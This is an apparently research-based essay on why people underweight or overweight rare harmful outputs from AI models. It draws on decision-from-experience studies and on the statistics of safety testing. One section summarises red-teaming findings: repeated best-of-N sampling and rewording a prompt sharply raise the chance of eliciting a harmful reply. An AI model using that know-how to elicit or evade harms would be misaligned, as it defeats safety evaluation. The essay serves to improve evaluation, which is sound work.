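The observed failure rate is right on average at any sample size, so Broadwater's conclusion that small samples systematically underestimate it is not strictly correct. The share of prompts with at least one failure does grow with more replies. The range of 20 to 50 also reflects how common these failures were. They included incoherent answers as well as harmful ones and made up about 14% of replies in the three-reply test. For a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an estimate based on 50 replies would usually still be zero, so it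 would look settled too.

### When some prompts are riskier than others

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that every output has the same chance of being harmful. That assumption was wrong in Broadwater's three-reply test, where the average failure rate was 14.4%. If every reply had had that chance of failing, about 63% of the combinations would have shown no failure in three replies. The actual figure was 81.7%, because the failures were concentrated in a small number of prompts, some of which failed all three times.

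In an extreme case, a model always responds harmfully to one prompt in every 1,000 and never to the rest, so its overall harm probability is 1 in 1,000. A tester who sends 3,000 randomly chosen prompts once each has a 95% chance of finding a harmful output, as the formula predicts. A tester who instead picks one prompt at random and sends it 3,000 times has a 0.1% chance.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied repeated attempts to get harmful answers from a model. They assume that the chance of success varies between questions according to a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After N attempts at each question, the share of questions that have never produced a harmful answer is approximately

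[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Here, Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The important part is N^(−α), which shrinks much more slowly than (1 − p)ⁿ because the riskiest questions produce harm in the first few attempts and the remaining ones have the lowest harm probabilities.

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues drew each question's harm probability from a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which has a mean of about 9%. If every question had that mean probability, only about 1 in 14,000 would produce no harmful output in 100 attempts. With the beta distribution, about 26% produce none in 100 attempts and 11% produce none in 1,000. An evaluator who assumed that all questions were alike would take the questions with no harmful output to be safe, though many would produce one with more attempts.

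Test designers often write many variations on the same few templates, and a model tends to respond to them similarly, which makes the sample effectively smaller. To adjust for this, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. The chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm rises from 59% to roughly 86%, although Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate.

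Even a published count can be hard to interpret when some prompts are riskier than others. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive individual replies, and readers can't calculate the percentage of harmful replies from the published figures.

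Small changes in wording can matter more than the number of attempts. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to the original wording about once in 8 million tries, and to the riskiest of 25 rewrites 28% of the time. A tester could send the original wording all day without seeing a harmful reply, while a user who phrased it differently might get one within a few tries.

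Sending many different prompts helps only if they resemble the ones that users will send. Kaur compared the test sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks. But without evidence that they do, finding no harmful outputs in the test doesn't put an upper limit on how often the model will cause harm after release.

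## Does the gap remain once the rare outcome has been seen?

If people neglect a rare outcome only because they haven't seen it, more samples should fix the problem. A company could have its testers read more outputs or pool their counts, and the testers would respond sensibly to what they found. But if people also discount rare outcomes they have seen, a tester may find a dangerous output and still approve the model, and reading more outputs may not change her mind.

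To find out which is true, researchers give samplers and readers the same information and check whether they still choose differently.

### Equal information

The simplest method is to make the samples large. Some experimenters have required people to draw about 100 times, or paid them more so that they would choose to draw more. Others drew the outcomes without replacement from a fixed set, so that people who reached the end had seen each outcome exactly as often as its probability implied. A computer can also steer the draws towards the true odds while people still decide when to stop. In another method, called yoking, the experimenter shows one person a description of the frequencies that someone else saw.

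Wulff and colleagues collected eleven results from experiments of these kinds:

| How the researchers equalised the information | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher payments, to encourage more sampling | 13.0 |
| A large fixed number of draws | 14.8, 14.8, 19.8 |
| A large fixed number of draws without replacement | 18.7, 22.7 |
| Draws steered towards the true odds | 4.1, 26.1 |
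| One person's sample shown to another as a description | 4.8, 10.0 |
| Only choices where the sample matched the odds | 3.5 |

The weighted average gap was 14.8 points, no smaller than the 10 to 13 points found in ordinary free sampling. This is probably because these experiments mostly offered a safe option. In the pool as a whole, a safe option was available in 84% of the choices made after a fixed number of draws and in all of the choices made after steered draws. The ordinary gap for choices with a safe option is about 20 points, so equalising the information seems to have removed roughly a quarter of it.

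The largest and smallest gaps in the table come from the same experiment, by Camilleri and Newell. The gap was 26.1 points across all choices, but it fell to 3.5 when they kept only the choices of people who had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied. Missing information explained nearly all of the gap, at least in that experiment.

Some of these methods have side effects. Yoking can make the gap look too small. If a sampler draws only zeros from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32, the matching reader is told that the gamble always pays 0 and chooses between that and a sure 3. Both will take the 3, so the pair can't show a gap. With steered draws and decks, each outcome changes the chances of the next, so a 32 becomes more likely after a long run of zeros from a deck.

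To avoid these side effects, Wulff and colleagues searched ordinary experiments for choices made after people had seen samples that happened to be close to the true odds. They found 3,681 such choices, 8.9% of those they searched, and the gap remained. Five of the six problems with at least 40 such choices showed a gap in the usual direction.

A sample could meet their definition of a match and still underrepresent the rare outcome, though. They compared how often the gamble's non-zero outcome appeared in the sample with its probability, and allowed a difference of up to a tenth of that probability. For an 80% chance of winning 4, a sample with anything from 72% to 88% wins counted as a match. The rare outcome in that gamble is winning nothing, so someone with a matching sample could have seen it 12% of the time instead of 20%.

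Experience can also change the choices of people who know the exact odds. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose 25 times between a sure 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with a probability of 1% and 1 otherwise. Both options were worth 2 on average, and everyone had read a full description of them. People took the gamble 55% of the time in the first five rounds, before they saw any results. Once they saw the result of each choice, the figure fell to 41%. Most of them probably never saw the gamble pay 101.

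### One experiment, four possible causes

Cubitt and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of the gap in a single experiment. They randomly assigned 198 people to five groups, which learned in different ways about virtual decks containing cards of two colours.

| Group | How people learned the odds | Record of the cards on screen? | Told they had seen the whole deck? |
|---|---|---|---|
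| Description | Read the percentages | Not needed | Not needed |
| Full record | Drew all 40 cards | Yes | Yes |
| No record | Drew all 40 cards | No | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Drew all 40 cards | Yes | No |
| Restricted | Drew 18 cards | Yes | No |

The description and full-record groups had the same information in different forms. Removing the record tests the effect of memory. Not telling people they have seen the whole deck tests whether they dislike uncertain odds, and cutting the sample to 18 cards tests the effect of unrepresentative samples.

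After drawing the cards, people learned what each colour was worth and chose between betting on the deck and taking a sure amount. For a 10% chance of winning £16, the first sure amount was £1.60, the expected value of the bet. The sure amount was then raised or lowered in later choices to find the amount each person considered as good as the bet.

On the first choices, the gap between the readers and all samplers combined was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Only one cause had a statistically significant effect by itself. People gave the rare colour much less weight in their choices when it made up a smaller share of the 18 cards than of the deck.

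The other causes may still matter. Each shifted choices in the usual direction, but the groups had only about 40 people each. The no-record group differed from the readers by slightly more than the average gap in the meta-analysis, yet that difference was not significant. So the experiment could easily have missed a gap of average size.

The finding that readers and samplers both overweighted rare events comes from a second analysis, in which Cubitt and colleagues used all the choices to estimate how much weight people gave to each probability. Among the readers and the three groups that saw the whole deck, only one of the 36 estimates broke this pattern. It was for the rarest prize, which had a 2.5% probability, in the group that had to rely on memory. This may be chance, but it's the case that most resembles a tester trying to remember a rare failure.

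### Can the two sets of results be reconciled?

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Wulff and colleagues accept that the samplers in their matched choices may also have overweighted rare events, though less than readers did, and the gap is in the same direction in both sets.

The size of the gap is harder to reconcile. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart ran the two experiments in the first table that drew outcomes without replacement, and found gaps of about 19 and 23 points. In the experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, the most similar group, which had no record, showed a gap of only about ten points.

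One possible reason is that participants in the newer experiment saw only colours while they sampled and learned the payoffs afterwards. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) describes work by Fox and colleagues that used the same order, and those participants also chose as if they overweighted rare events. Having to connect a colour with a prize may make people think about how common the colour was overall, as a stated probability does.

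Fox and colleagues also got readers to choose like samplers. Some people read that they would win $150 if a 12-sided die landed on 1 or 2. Others read a table that listed the payoff for each of the 12 faces. Those who read the sentence made the choices people usually make from descriptions, while those who read the table showed the opposite pattern. If this carries over to AI, an evaluator who scrolls through a spreadsheet of 1,000 results may choose more like a sampler than one who reads "0.1% harmful", even though both have the same information.

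A tester normally sees any harm as she reads each output, so she is more like the people who saw payoffs while sampling. Harmful outputs are also losses, and Cubitt and colleagues tested only gains. Their finding that people overweight rare events after complete samples is therefore weak evidence that testers will do the same.

Missing information probably causes most, but not all, of the gap in free sampling. The part it doesn't explain may be much larger in repeated choice, where even after 100 draws people in Camilleri and Newell's experiment strongly favoured the options that were usually better.

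### Recency and the freedom to stop

People might discount a rare outcome because they saw it too long ago. Studies of free sampling disagreed about this for years. Of 21 that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that later draws had more influence on the final choice, nine found no difference, and two found that earlier draws had more influence.

Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who decides when to stop drawing. Wulff and colleagues divided people's draws into an earlier and a later part and checked which better predicted their choice. When people could stop whenever they liked, the later part predicted it better by about four to eight percentage points, depending on how the researchers divided the draws. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, both parts predicted it equally well.

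Forgetting does not easily explain this. The fixed samples were generally longer, so people should have forgotten more of the early draws and shown a stronger recency effect.

A more promising explanation is that people stop sampling when they see something decisive. Suppose a tester reads outputs until she has made up her mind. The 30th gives instructions for making a poison, so she stops and rejects the model. The last output she read predicts her decision, even if she remembers all thirty equally well.

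Alternatively, people who can stop at any time may update their judgment after each draw, while people with a fixed number of draws can wait and judge the whole sample at the end. Wulff and colleagues don't consider either explanation settled. They also point out that stopping early after a striking outcome can't by itself make people underweight rare events. A fixed quota might therefore keep the last few outputs from influencing testers too much, but it wouldn't necessarily make them take a rare failure more seriously.

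### Deciding from a few memories

According to the hypothesis of reliance on small samples, people may remember many outcomes but base each decision on only a few of them, so they can neglect a rare outcome even after seeing it many times.

Suppose that releasing a system gains 1, but with a probability of 5% it costs 30 instead. The average result is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55

Withholding the system gains and costs nothing, so it is the better choice. A manager has seen hundreds of outcomes, including plenty of failures, but when she has to decide, five of them come to mind at random. The chance that none of the five is a failure is

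0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

In that case she recalls only gains and favours release. If even one of the five is a failure, their average is at best (4 − 30) / 5 = −5.2, and she favours withholding. So she favours release 77% of the time, although she has seen more than enough failures to learn that withholding is the better choice.

Seeing more outcomes won't help her if she still recalls only five. Recalling more would help. She would favour release 60% of the time with ten memories and 36% with twenty. But the problem is worse when failures are rarer. If 1 in 1,000 outputs fails and each failure causes a loss of 1,550, the average loss is about the same, but she favours release 99.5% of the time with five memories and 98% with twenty.

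The hypothesis can also explain why people who have sampled a gamble can estimate the frequency of its rare outcome fairly well and still choose as if it were rarer. The manager may think about her whole experience and correctly answer "about 5%" when someone asks how often releases fail, but not think about the frequency at all when she has to choose.

According to Erev and Marx, models built on the assumption that people pick memories at random won four competitions in which researchers tried to predict people's choices. These wins don't show that people really pick memories this way, and there is evidence that they don't.

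In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) propose that people think back to situations like the present one, such as those that followed the same sequence of outcomes. This can work well when outcomes follow a pattern, but otherwise it leaves people with a small and unhelpful sample.

A recent loss can make people more willing to gamble. Erev and Marx illustrate this with a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that gains 1 with a probability of 90% and loses 10 otherwise. By the 64th round, someone who has just seen three gains in a row can look back on about 44 similar situations, while someone who has seen one loss in the last three rounds can find fewer than five. Such a small sample often contains no further losses, so the gamble looks profitable to the second person about 60% of the time, compared with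 just under 50% for the first.

In experiments where people see the results of both options, their reactions do rise and fall in this way, a pattern called the wavy recency effect. They are least likely to make the choice that the rare outcome supports three rounds after it happens, and most likely to make it 11 to 16 rounds after. However, Plonsky and Erev (2017) found in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* that rare losses produce this pattern only when people see both results, so we shouldn't expect it in people who use just one AI model.

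People can also overlook a rare loss because of how they compare options. De Palma and colleagues describe a study by Hills and Hertwig in which people who kept switching between two options tended to choose the one that won more rounds, regardless of how much it won or lost by. People who drew several times from one option before trying the other paid more attention to rare extreme outcomes. Testers who compare two models' replies one prompt at a time might make the same mistake. If they only counted wins, they would choose a model that gave the better reply to 95 prompts and dangerous advice on the other five.

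### Is a short-sighted minority responsible?

The average of people's choices may not describe how any one person chooses. Perhaps most people respond sensibly to rare losses, while a minority forgets them almost at once.

This possibility came up in a debate over an experiment by Yakobi and three colleagues. They had 246 people choose repeatedly among three options and showed them what every option paid in each round. In one version, a safe option always paid 0.6 points. A moderately risky option paid 2 points minus a tax but had a 3% chance of losing 20, and a riskier, untaxed option paid 1.5 but had a 6% chance of losing 20. When the tax rose from 0.4 to 0.8, many people moved to the riskiest option, and the rate of 20-point losses rose from 2.6% to 3.8%.

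Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, explained these choices with a model in which people keep one running impression of each option and update it after every round:

new impression = (1 − α) × old impression + α × latest payoff

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. When it is 0.9, an outcome keeps a tenth of its influence after one more round and a hundredth after two.

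The estimates of α for each person fell into two large groups. For 64% of people, α was at most 0.15, so much earlier outcomes still counted. For 32%, α was at least 0.85, so only the last one or two outcomes mattered.

The short-sighted people reacted to large losses, but only briefly. Immediately after one, their odds of choosing the safe option were about 2.6 times as high as usual, but the odds returned to normal a round later. The other group stayed more cautious for at least three rounds. When there was a tax, the short-sighted people suffered 3.1 large losses on average, compared with 1.8 for the others. If testers differ in the same way, a company might do better to identify the short-sighted ones than to retrain everybody.

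In *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) tested this account against random recall, which replaces the running impression with the average of a few randomly chosen past rounds and keeps the rest of the model the same. They used each person's choices at some tax levels to predict that person's choices at another. Random recall gave better predictions for 157 of the 246 people (64%).

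The running-impression model also exaggerated the influence of the latest round. People were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option just after it had paid best than at other times, while the model predicted a difference of 41 points. The model also predicted two separate groups, which didn't appear in the raw choices. Erev and colleagues think habit partly explains these mismatches. People often repeat their last choice whatever it paid. Neither model accounts for this habit, but it distorts the running-impression model's estimates much more.

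This weakens the case for a separate short-sighted group but doesn't rule one out, because the running-impression model still did better for about a third of the participants. The results also suggest that the manager who recalls five outcomes is an extreme case, since people recalled an estimated 20 rounds in two of the experiment's three groups and 10 in the third.

Erev and colleagues expect the random-recall model to fail when people can spot a pattern. If a risky option pays off every fifth round, most people will soon learn to wait for it. Harmful outputs often have a pattern too, because some kinds of request are much riskier than others. A tester who notices that a model fails mainly on questions about drug doses may think of those failures whenever a similar question comes up. The random-recall model fits better when the tester sees failures scattered across unrelated requests.

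### Weighting, ambiguity and confidence

Someone may remember a rare outcome but still give its frequency less weight than a reader gives the same stated probability. *Experienced vs. Described Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv, 2011) measured how people value amounts of money, how much they dislike losses, and how they weight probabilities. The first two did not differ significantly between described and experienced probabilities, so the weights are a more likely source of the gap.

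Attempts to measure those weights have produced conflicting results. Wulff and colleagues list 32 analyses. Twelve found that samplers underweighted rare events, and 17 found that they overweighted them, though three of those 17 found less overweighting than among readers. One found neither, and two were inconclusive. Two research teams reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

Differences in the choices people faced may explain some of this. When Wulff and colleagues fitted weights to the pooled data, samplers seemed to weight frequencies about correctly if one option was safe, and to overweight low frequencies if both options were risky. Wulff and colleagues advise caution about these estimates.

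Some samplers may ignore probabilities and choose the option with the higher average payoff in their sample, a strategy called the natural-mean heuristic. Among people who had seen every possible outcome, about 66% of choices fitted this strategy. People who read descriptions of the options chose the one with the higher expected value about 55% of the time. A tester who averaged outcomes in this way would give a harmful output the right weight for its frequency in her sample, provided she judged realistically how bad the harm would be.

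Unlike readers, samplers also don't know the exact odds. Many people dislike betting on unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. This could make a gamble less attractive to someone who has sampled it than to someone who has read about it. But it can't explain the usual gap alone, because samplers take more risks than readers when the rare outcome is bad. The experiment by Cubitt and colleagues also gives this explanation little support, since people made similar choices whether or not they knew they had seen the whole deck.

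Not knowing the exact odds also limits how sure a person can be that one option is better. Releasing the system that gains 1 or loses 30 is worthwhile only if it fails less than about 3.2% of the time. Someone who has seen one failure in 20 outcomes and someone who has seen 50 in 1,000 have both observed a 5% failure rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25% for the small sample and from 3.7% to 6.5% for the large one. Only the person with the large sample can be fairly sure that releasing the system is a mistake.

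In the yoking experiments, a reader who sees "10%" will probably treat it as exact, while the sampler who supplied the figure may know that it rests on one loss in ten draws. Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010) draw a similar distinction between probabilities that people know in advance and those that they estimate from observations, and argue that the two can lead to substantially different choices. A gap that remains after yoking may therefore be partly a reasonable response to weaker evidence. But lower confidence doesn't predict underweighting in particular, because it could equally make a tester keep sampling or play safe.

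### After one harmful output

Suppose a tester reads 200 outputs from a model, and only the 100th is harmful. The model's true rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 1,000, so she has seen harm at five times that rate. The explanations predict different behavior from her.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Missing information only | She acts on a rate of 1 in 200 and is too worried. |
| Stopping at a decisive outcome | If she is free to stop, she may reject the model at the 100th output. If she must read all 200, the position of the harmful one makes no difference. |
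| Random recall of five outputs | She has a 2.5% chance of recalling the harmful one. Otherwise, she approves the model. |
| Recall of similar situations | With full feedback, her caution fades within a few outputs and returns about 11 to 16 outputs later. |
| Short-sightedness | She is cautious about the next output and then carries on as before. |
| Different probability weighting | She gives the harm somewhat more or less weight than 1 in 200 warrants. The evidence is divided on which. |
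| Ambiguity aversion | She is more cautious than someone who reads that 0.5% of outputs are harmful. |
| Low statistical confidence | She may ask for more outputs, because her sample is compatible with rates from about 0.01% to 2.8%. |

The predictions about similar situations and short-sightedness come from work on repeated choice, so they apply better to a user who decides each time whether to rely on the model than to a tester who makes one decision at the end. The tester could lose interest in the harmful output while reading a hundred more.

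The explanations also have different implications for whether more testing would help. Suppose a tester has seen one harmful output in 200, then reads another 800 that are all harmless. If her only problem was an unrepresentative sample, her estimate falls to the correct 1 in 1,000. If she decides from five random memories, her chance of recalling the harmful output falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, and she becomes even more likely to ignore it.

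Random recall also assumes that a harmful output is no easier to remember than a harmless one. That may be reasonable for a loss of 32 points, but a tester may find it hard to forget a reply that encourages a teenager to starve herself. If that reply were twenty times as likely to come to mind as any other, the tester's chance of recalling it among five memories from the original 200 outputs would rise from 2.5% to 38%. The tester might then give it too much weight instead of too little.

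## When do people give rare events too much weight?

People often overestimate rare dangers when asked about them. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) cites a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the true figure was 0.04%. In another survey, Americans put a smoker's chance of developing lung cancer at 38%, when it was between 6% and 13%. If people judge AI models in the same way, they may worry too much about rare harmful outputs. But people can overestimate a danger and still give it little weight when they act.

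### High estimates and risky choices

Barron and Yechiam asked 24 students at the Technion to choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lost the same amount on average, and the students saw the results of both after every round. In the second half, they also estimated the chance that the gamble would lose 20 points in the next round.

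The students' average estimate of the chance of the loss was 27%, although they had seen it in only about 16% of rounds. With a 27% chance of losing 20, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, so anyone acting on that estimate should have accepted the sure loss of 3. Yet the students gambled in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the chance of the loss and chose as if they underweighted it, so the averages don't just combine some students who overestimated with others who gambled.

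The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. All the students saw the same sequence of outcomes, and only five of its 15 losses fell in the second half, so the gamble was the better option in that half.

Two further experiments used fresh random draws over 400 rounds. In one, 40 students chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 15% chance of a bad outcome. They estimated that chance at 22% but still gambled 81% of the time. In the other, 20 students chose between a sure 2.7 points and a 15% chance of winning 18. They estimated the chance of winning at 21% but gambled only 23% of the time, so a general liking for risk can't explain both results.

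Barron and Yechiam suggest that rare outcomes stand out in memory, which raises people's estimates of how often they occur, but that people choose based on a few past outcomes, which often don't include the rare one. Random error could also raise the estimates, because an estimate can be further above 15% than below it.

Erev and Plonsky (2023), in *The J/DM Separation Paradox and the Reliance on the Small Samples Hypothesis*, say that researchers can't ask people to estimate a rare outcome's probability without naming the outcome, and that naming it makes people give it more weight. Written odds have the same effect. De Palma and colleagues point out that "32 with probability 0.1; 0 otherwise" gives both outcomes similar prominence, while someone who draws from the gamble sees mostly zeros.

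According to Erev and Plonsky, feedback weakens the effect of naming. The 400-round experiment with the rare bad outcome fits this, because the students gambled 79% of the time before anyone asked them for estimates and 81% afterwards. Students who thought the bad outcome was more likely still gambled less.

An evaluator might therefore make opposite errors depending on the question. If she is asked how likely a model is to explain how to make a poison, the question makes her think about that output, and her estimate may be too high. She may not think about it when she is asked whether to release the model, so she may approve a model that she would reject if she used her own estimate.

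This prediction is most reliable for harms the evaluator has seen several times, as the students had. If she has instead read 200 outputs and all were harmless, she may estimate the probability of harm at zero and approve the model, so that both her estimate and her decision underweight the harm. Or she may say "1%" to be careful, which is ten times too high if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

### Do extreme outcomes make up for being rare?

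Harmful outputs may be easier to remember than ordinary ones because they are so bad. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2013) concluded from four experiments in *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience* that people give too much weight to the best and worst outcomes they experience in a particular setting.

In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of the task. Students learned how many points pictured doors gave by trying them. In one pair, one door always gave 20 points and the other gave 0 or 40. In a second pair, one door always gave 60 and the other gave 40 or 80. When each risky outcome had a 50% chance throughout, students chose the risky door about 20 percentage points more often in the second pair. Extra weight on the best outcome in the session (80) and the worst (0) would produce this difference.

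People can keep giving extreme outcomes too much weight for days. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports an experiment in which 277 people learned about risky options and then chose between them up to a week later.

These outcomes were extreme but common. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues tested outcomes that were both extreme and rare in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023). They assigned 250 students to two groups, and students in both groups saw the results of both options after every choice. The rare outcome always had a 10% chance, and both options paid the same on average.

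| Sure option | Gamble | Rare outcome | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 4 | 10% chance of losing 40, otherwise 0 | Bad and extreme | 79% |
| Win 36 | 90% chance of winning 40, otherwise 0 | Bad but not extreme | 91% |
| Win 4 | 10% chance of winning 40, otherwise 0 | Good and extreme | 24% |
| Lose 36 | 90% chance of losing 40, otherwise 0 | Good but not extreme | 7% |

Extremity reduced the underweighting by 12 points for bad outcomes and 18 for good ones, but did not come close to eliminating it. Even these reductions may have another cause, because the students gambled more with gains than with losses in both comparisons, and a general preference for gambling with gains would produce the same pattern.

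A loss of 40 points is also only mildly extreme, and an AI model's worst output could be far more memorable. Mason and colleagues reproduced their results with a psychological model in which people recall three past outcomes and are somewhat more likely to recall extreme ones. In such a model, for people to recall an outcome in half their decisions, it would have to be about 2.3 times as memorable as any other if they had seen it 10% of the time, and about 260 times as memorable if they had seen it once in 1,000 times. A reply that encouraged a child to kill himself might well be that memorable, but a subtly wrong drug dose probably wouldn't be, even if it could also kill someone.

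### Who keeps using a model after a bad result?

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that people who simply repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't can look risk-averse even if they don't dislike risk. They abandon an option after an early bad result, a pattern called the hot stove effect.

The bias arises because people correct overly favorable opinions of a model more often than overly unfavorable ones. Someone who overrates a model keeps using it and eventually sees it fail, while someone who underrates it stops using it and learns nothing more. Denrell and Le Mens (2023), in *The Hot Stove Effect*, explain that even a rational learner can end up with this bias, because exploring an option that looks bad may not be worthwhile. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to people who merely use an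 option less when they think it is worse.

If 1,000 people each make up to 200 requests to a model with a harm probability of 1 in 1,000, and they notice every harmful output and quit after the first, about 181 will quit and about 819 will see no harmful outputs. Those who quit will have seen one harmful output in at most 200 requests, which is at least five times the true rate. Everyone remembers their own experience correctly, but the former users overestimate the risk and the current users underestimate it. A company that surveyed only its current users would conclude that the model never produced harmful outputs.

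*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) compares the hot stove effect with reliance on small samples. Forty-two students in Kyoto chose 400 times between a sure 3 points and a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise zero. They saw only the result of the option they picked. Reliance on small samples should make people neglect the rare zero and gamble, while the hot stove effect should make them avoid the gamble after a zero. The students gambled 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev. Fujikawa concludes that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

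Individual students differed widely from the average. Five gambled in more than 90% of rounds and eight in fewer than 5%. Three of those eight tried the gamble exactly once, which is consistent with getting a zero and giving up. Two others never tried it, so a bad result can't explain their choices.

Early bad luck seems to matter much less when people have to keep sampling. In two experiments with 382 students, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues varied the odds of the risky doors early in the session and then reversed them. Students regularly had to open the only door they were shown, so they couldn't avoid any option for good. By the end, their choices showed no effect of the early odds. In a third experiment, however, an extra door with unusually good and bad outcomes affected later choices only if it appeared early.

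The hot stove effect is therefore more likely to affect users, who can switch to another model, than testers with a fixed number of outputs to read. It can also spread beyond the people who had the bad experience. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" in shared valuations. For example, if a few early harmful outputs led to a poor rating for a model, people whose better experiences would have raised the rating might not try it.

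### Reading about an AI incident

A news story about a harmful output describes what happened but rarely gives a probability. Even a model that is very rarely harmful will produce some harmful outputs if enough people use it, and any of them could become a story. A reader learns that the harm is possible, but not how many harmless replies the model gave. A regular user may have seen thousands of harmless replies and no harmful ones, but also lacks enough information to estimate the rate of harmful outputs.

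A story about a harmful output may have more influence if it upsets people. Rottenstreich and Hsee, cited by De Palma and colleagues, found that people's weighting of probabilities was more distorted for an electric shock than for a payment of money. Someone upset by a story may react much the same way whether the harm happens once in a thousand requests or once in a billion.

Experiments with warnings give indirect evidence about how people react to descriptions of AI risks. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied trust in language models as a source of health information. The 384 people who received information about the risks reported trust 0.45 standard deviations lower than the 116 who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were about deciding when to rely on a model.

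*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used a chatbot. Afterwards, participants thought its answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed. Regular use may have made that trust harder to shift, although the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Making a risk vivid doesn't always change attitudes either. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI tool to write personalised scenarios about policy risks, which made those risks feel closer. Compared with the attitudes of people who had read a short written scenario, theirs did not clearly change in the first study but moved by about half a standard deviation in the second.

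None of these experiments compared people who had read about a real incident with people who regularly used the same model. A survey of both groups would not show whether reading or use caused any difference in their judgments, because people who already trust AI may use it more and those who already distrust it may read more about its failures.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that wrong AI suggestions misled 32% of people with previous experience of AI and 40% of those without. The experienced group also accepted correct suggestions slightly less often when their own answer was wrong. Using AI may have made them more sceptical, or they may have been harder to persuade before they tried it.

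*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tracked students' attitudes before and after courses in which some had AI assistance. Concern about inaccurate answers fell more among students with AI assistance than in the control group, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation. The students with assistance may have become complacent, but they may also have correctly learned that most of the answers were accurate.

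Barron and Yechiam studied reactions to much more serious events, suicide bombings. In 2002 they questioned 85 Israeli students about a 700-day period with bombings on 71 days. Some students rated how cautious they felt on different days, and others rated how likely another attack was, both on a five-point scale. Caution averaged 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. But students rated another attack as less likely after a fatal attack (2.21) than after a day without one (3.52).

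Attacks were in fact almost twice as common on the day after another attack, although this could be due to chance. The students also reported their behavior from memory, and nobody checked it. If people react to AI incidents the same way, a serious incident could make users more careful even while they believe another is unlikely. Polling users only about the chance of another incident would not reveal that caution.

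### Conditions that favour each error

Whether people give a rare harm too little or too much weight depends on what they have seen, what they are asked and whether they can walk away.

| Condition | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A short sample contains no harmful output | Too little weight | Gambles and probability theory |
| The person chooses many times and keeps seeing the results of both options | Too little weight in choices, even if her estimates are too high | Gambles |
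| Someone asks her how likely a particular harm is | Estimates that are too high | Gambles and surveys about other dangers |
| The harm is the worst outcome she remembers | More weight, but often still too little | Gambles |
| She sees a harmful output early and can stop using the model | Too much weight, which later experience doesn't correct | Gambles and theory |
| She reads a vivid report that gives no rate | Probably too much weight | Inferred from described gambles and warnings |

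Several of these conditions can apply to one person in turn. A manager who reads about a chatbot's dangerous advice may be too worried to let her staff use it. If she later allows it and sees hundreds of good answers, her worry may fade until she gives the danger too little weight. If she bans it, she has no experience of her own to weigh against the story.

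## Do people who use or monitor AI systems show the gap?

The closest thing to a direct test is *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018). In two experiments, people tried to spot phishing emails with advice from an automated detector. The researchers varied how reliable the detector was, whether people read a description of its reliability, and whether they received feedback while using it.

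Feedback brought people's trust in the detector closer to the level its reliability warranted, both in their behaviour and in the trust they reported. People who read a description of its reliability said they trusted it more, but apparently didn't follow its advice any more closely.

This gap differs from the one in the gambling experiments, which concerns how much weight people give to rare outcomes. Chen and colleagues asked which kind of information changes behaviour at all. They found that experience helps people respond to a system's errors, so their result is not evidence that experienced users neglect those errors.

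The detector's errors were also common. Chen and colleagues say their results extend the description–experience gap from rare events to common ones. A similar experiment with 510 people used detectors that were wrong on 10% or 40% of emails. Each person judged 20 emails, so even the better detector made about two errors. A sample of 20 outputs would rarely include a harmful output that occurs once in 1,000.

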